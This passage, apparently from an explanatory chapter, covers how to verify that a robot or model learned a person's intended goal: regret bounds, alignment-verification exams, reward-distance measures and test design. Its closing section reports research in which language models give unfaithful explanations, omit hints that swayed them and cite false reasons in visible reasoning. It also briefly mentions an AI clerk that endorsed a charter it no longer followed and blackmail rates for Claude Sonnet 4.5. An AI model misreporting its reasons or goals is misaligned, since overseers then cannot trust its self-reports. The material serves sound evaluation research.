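| B: also avoid the rug | 0 | 0.47 | 0.984 |
| C: also keep to the wall | 7 | 0.47 | 0.001 |

The policy's regret is within one step only if the goal is B, so the robot's confidence in its policy equals the probability of B. That probability is 0.47 after the first walk, which is too low to pass, and 0.98 after the second, which is high enough.

The result depends on the room. In the first room, the long route is best under both B and C, so the robot's confidence in taking it is already 0.94 after one walk and rises to 0.99 after a second walk along the same route. The robot would then pass the check even though the walks don't show whether the person cares about the rug or the wall. That does no harm if the robot stays in the first room, but otherwise it should calculate its regret for the rooms where it will work.

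The test also leaves out any goal that isn't on the list. If we add the fourth goal from earlier, under which the person dislikes both crossing the rug and leaving the wall, the probability of B after both walks falls to 0.87. Going round the rug has a regret of two steps under the new goal, so the robot now fails the test after the same demonstrations.

A designer can only add goals that the robot can represent. Suppose the person was really avoiding a vase that stood on the rug in both rooms, and the robot has no concept of a vase. Its confidence would still be 0.98, and another walk like the second would raise it to 0.998. If someone then moved the vase to the bare floor, the robot might drive into it. Trinh and colleagues state that they assume the robot and the demonstrator share the same features, which is false in this case. The calculation also relies on the behavioural model, which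 may be wrong.

### A short exam for any robot

A person who knows what she wants can test a robot from the outside by asking it questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of questions that separates robots with acceptable policies from the rest. A policy is acceptable if its regret under the person's reward function is at most ε from every starting situation. The same test should work for any robot, however it was trained.

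The main method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, so each question sets a condition on the robot's weights. For the rug, one question about the second room is enough, because any penalties that favour the long route there also favour it in the first room, as with the demonstrations. The robot has to strictly prefer the long route, since a robot that rates both routes equally might take the right one in the exam and the wrong one later.

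In a small grid with a goal, ordinary squares and water, two questions were enough to check what the robot had learned: whether it preferred reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary squares, and whether it preferred crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

This certainty requires a robot that consistently maximises some reward function and can answer questions about its rewards or preferences. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite exam can be conclusive if the examiner can only watch what the robot does. For instance, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between two routes will choose the correct one ten times in a row in about one of every 1,024 exams.

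People who teach by example often can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built exams from preferences. The person says which of two routes she prefers, and software turns her answers into questions for the robot. In simulated driving with a simulated person, an exam of six questions selected from 100 classified every test robot correctly. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy, so the method is much less dependable when the person's answers are uncertain.

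Checking a goal can take less evidence than finding it. Amin and Singh's learner can watch a person in any environment it chooses, but it needs more environments as the number of situations grows. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are always enough to check a rational robot, even for an infinite family of environments with the same situations and rewards. However, the examiner must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

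An outside examiner can also catch some faults that the robot's own calculation misses. The woman knows what a vase is even if the robot doesn't, so she can put one on the bare floor and watch what the robot does, but only if she thinks of trying it.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers who run simulations usually know the true reward function because they wrote it, so they can compare it directly with the one the robot inferred. But subtracting one from the other gives misleading results. In the coat example, the original and shaped rewards differed by 9 points at one step and 10 at another, yet they led to the same choices. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards with tiny values can also be almost equal and still rank every policy in reverse order.

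Gleave and colleagues' EPIC, presented in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first adjusts both rewards so that any potential shaping cancels out. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over many possible steps and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 if they are opposites. In experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well a robot would do with the learned reward, even in environments it had not seen.

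EPIC samples the start and end of each step independently, so it may need the reward for an impossible step, such as one from the kitchen table straight to the attic. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate for such steps because nothing like them occurred in training.

STARC uses the environment's transition function to avoid this. One version adjusts each reward by the value V of the situations before and after the step:

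adjusted reward = R − V(s) + γV(s′)

If an action can have several outcomes, the formula is averaged over them. V can come from any fixed policy. With the policy of always fetching the coat, both rewards in the coat example come out the same:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original, adjusted | Shaped, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table to door | 5 | 5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Table to hooks | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
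| Hooks to door | 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The only remaining fact is that going straight out is worse by 0.4 points, which is all that affects the person's choice. STARC then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. Because of the division, multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret and that a large one guarantees high worst-case regret. EPIC guarantees neither under their definition of regret, although its inventors proved a weaker bound for optimal policies. The tradeoff is that a STARC distance applies to only one environment. The two rewards in the slippery-floor example have a distance of 0 on the slippery floor but are opposites on the dry one.

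Both measures need a reference reward, and a person who could write one down would have less need for examples. The measures are therefore most useful for testing a learning method before anyone relies on it. They also don't work for a behavioural cloner, which has no reward function to compare.

### Saying it back, showing a plan and asking

A simpler check is for the robot to restate the goal: "You want me to reach the door and keep off the rug." The person then only has to spot any mistakes rather than compose a complete instruction. UI-Mate's users do something similar when they correct the names it gives to the parts of a task.

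She may also agree too quickly. "Keep off the rug" sounds right to someone who cares about the vase, because it describes everything she did. A restatement is easier to judge if it includes a consequence she might object to, such as "I'll leave the wall to keep off the rug, and I'll ignore anything standing on the floor." For a cloner, another model would have to write the restatement by watching the cloner or its examples, so the restatement would be a guess about the goal.

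A preview shows the route before the robot moves, which helps with details that are hard to put into words, such as how much room the robot will leave. But a preview in the first room would show the long route along the wall, which fits goals B and C equally well. The person would approve it without learning which goal the robot had inferred. Participants in Trinh and colleagues' study could judge a whole policy at once because it fitted on a small grid. For a household robot, someone has to choose which situations to preview.

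The robot can also ask a question. After the first walk, it could ask, "Would you go two steps out of your way to avoid the rug, even if that meant leaving the wall?" It gives yes a probability of 0.47, so an honest answer would provide almost one bit of information. An honest answer to "Do you care about anything besides reaching the door?" would provide only 0.32 bits, because the robot already gives yes a probability of 0.94.

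The more informative question isn't always more useful. If the robot only has to cross the first room, the answer to the question about leaving the wall can hardly change its route, since it should take the long way under both B and C. The other question is more useful here, because the robot would go straight across the floor if the answer were "no".

Trinh and colleagues' robot can choose what to ask about on this principle. It requests a demonstration from the situation where its regret might be greatest:

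next situation = the s with the highest α quantile of V_best(s) − V_robot(s)

For a robot that plans to go round the rug, that quantile after the first walk is 2 in the first room and 7 in the second, so it would ask for a walk in the second. On the grid and the road, choosing situations this way reduced the number of demonstrations by about 13% with no loss of accuracy. The same regret calculation could rank questions asked in words, but it would have the same blind spot, since the robot can't ask about a vase that it doesn't represent.

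### Rooms where the goals disagree

A test of behaviour is informative only if the goals under suspicion lead to different behaviour. Goal D in this table is the fourth goal, avoiding the rug and keeping to the wall:

| Test room | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug against the wall | Over the rug | Round it | Over the rug | Over the rug |
| No rug; the short route leaves the wall | Short route | Short route | Along the wall | Along the wall |
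| Rug on the open floor; both routes leave the wall | Over the rug | Round it | Over the rug | Round it |

The first room is the best single test of whether the robot has goal B, because only B makes it drive round the rug. If the robot drives over the rug, the person can't tell which of the other three goals it has. Together, the second and third rooms distinguish all four goals, because each room varies one thing and keeps the other the same. A person who wants to approve the robot can therefore start with the first room, but will need the other two if the robot has to be repaired.

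DeepMind's researchers used the same idea when they gave their agent an unreliable guide, and they compared the result with a failure of skill. The person should also rule out poor steering by first checking that the robot can follow a route round the rug. They should repeat each test several times.

She should also keep the test rooms out of the training examples. Otherwise the robot may learn the right answers for those rooms without learning the goal. The blackmail rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are some evidence of this risk.

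### Does a stated goal predict behaviour?

Language models can state goals fluently without acting on them. Baines and colleagues' AI clerk kept endorsing its charter after it had largely stopped following it. One way to test whether a stated goal is accurate is to see if it helps someone predict how the model's behaviour will change when the situation changes.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to explanations of single behaviours. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's answers to many prompts for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt, usually in five to 15 different ways, collects up to 30 new answers for each edit and counts how often the behaviour still occurs.

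In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that used a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the wrong range for the function's results. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made the mistake in one of 30 answers. The original names had apparently misled it. Presenting the function without the surrounding code made almost no difference, which ruled out that code as the cause.

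To score explanations, the researchers turned the edits into claims that a given change to the prompt would substantially alter the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. Five models of varying ability then predicted which claims were true, with and without the original model's explanation of what it had done.

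The explanations didn't help. After the original models were trained on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B mentioned it in 9% of its explanations, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in 38%.

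Visible reasoning can also be misleading about why a model made a choice. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 answers, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only four answers.

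Training models to answer yes-or-no questions about particular edits worked better. Both trained models became much better at predicting their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompts not covered in training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour equally well, so the researchers found no sign that a model can predict its own behaviour better than a well-informed observer can.

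Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. They scored a predictor by the chance that it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. The predictor scored 0.814 when it read only the conversation with Gemma, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it also had a tool. In an accompanying post, they advise treating any causal claim based on such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms it.

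CHIVE examined answers to ordinary prompts, mostly simple mistakes and odd choices, so it doesn't directly show how well models describe goals they learned from examples. They could do better or worse at that. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same kinds of tools did help in earlier studies, where researchers had fine-tuned a model to hide a quirk. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may leave similar traces. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a study by Mayne and colleagues in which models' explanations did help others predict the models' decisions about data in tables.

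The method carries over easily to examples in a prompt. If a model has seen the capitals of Japan, Chile and France and states its rule as "give the capital", the user can ask about Canada and see whether it answers Ottawa or Toronto. She can also replace one of the examples and see whether the answer changes. After fine-tuning, changing an example means training the model again, but changing the test question is still easy. For the robot, the user can move the rug, the vase or the furniture along the wall one at a time, and compare each new route with the one expected from the robot's stated goal.
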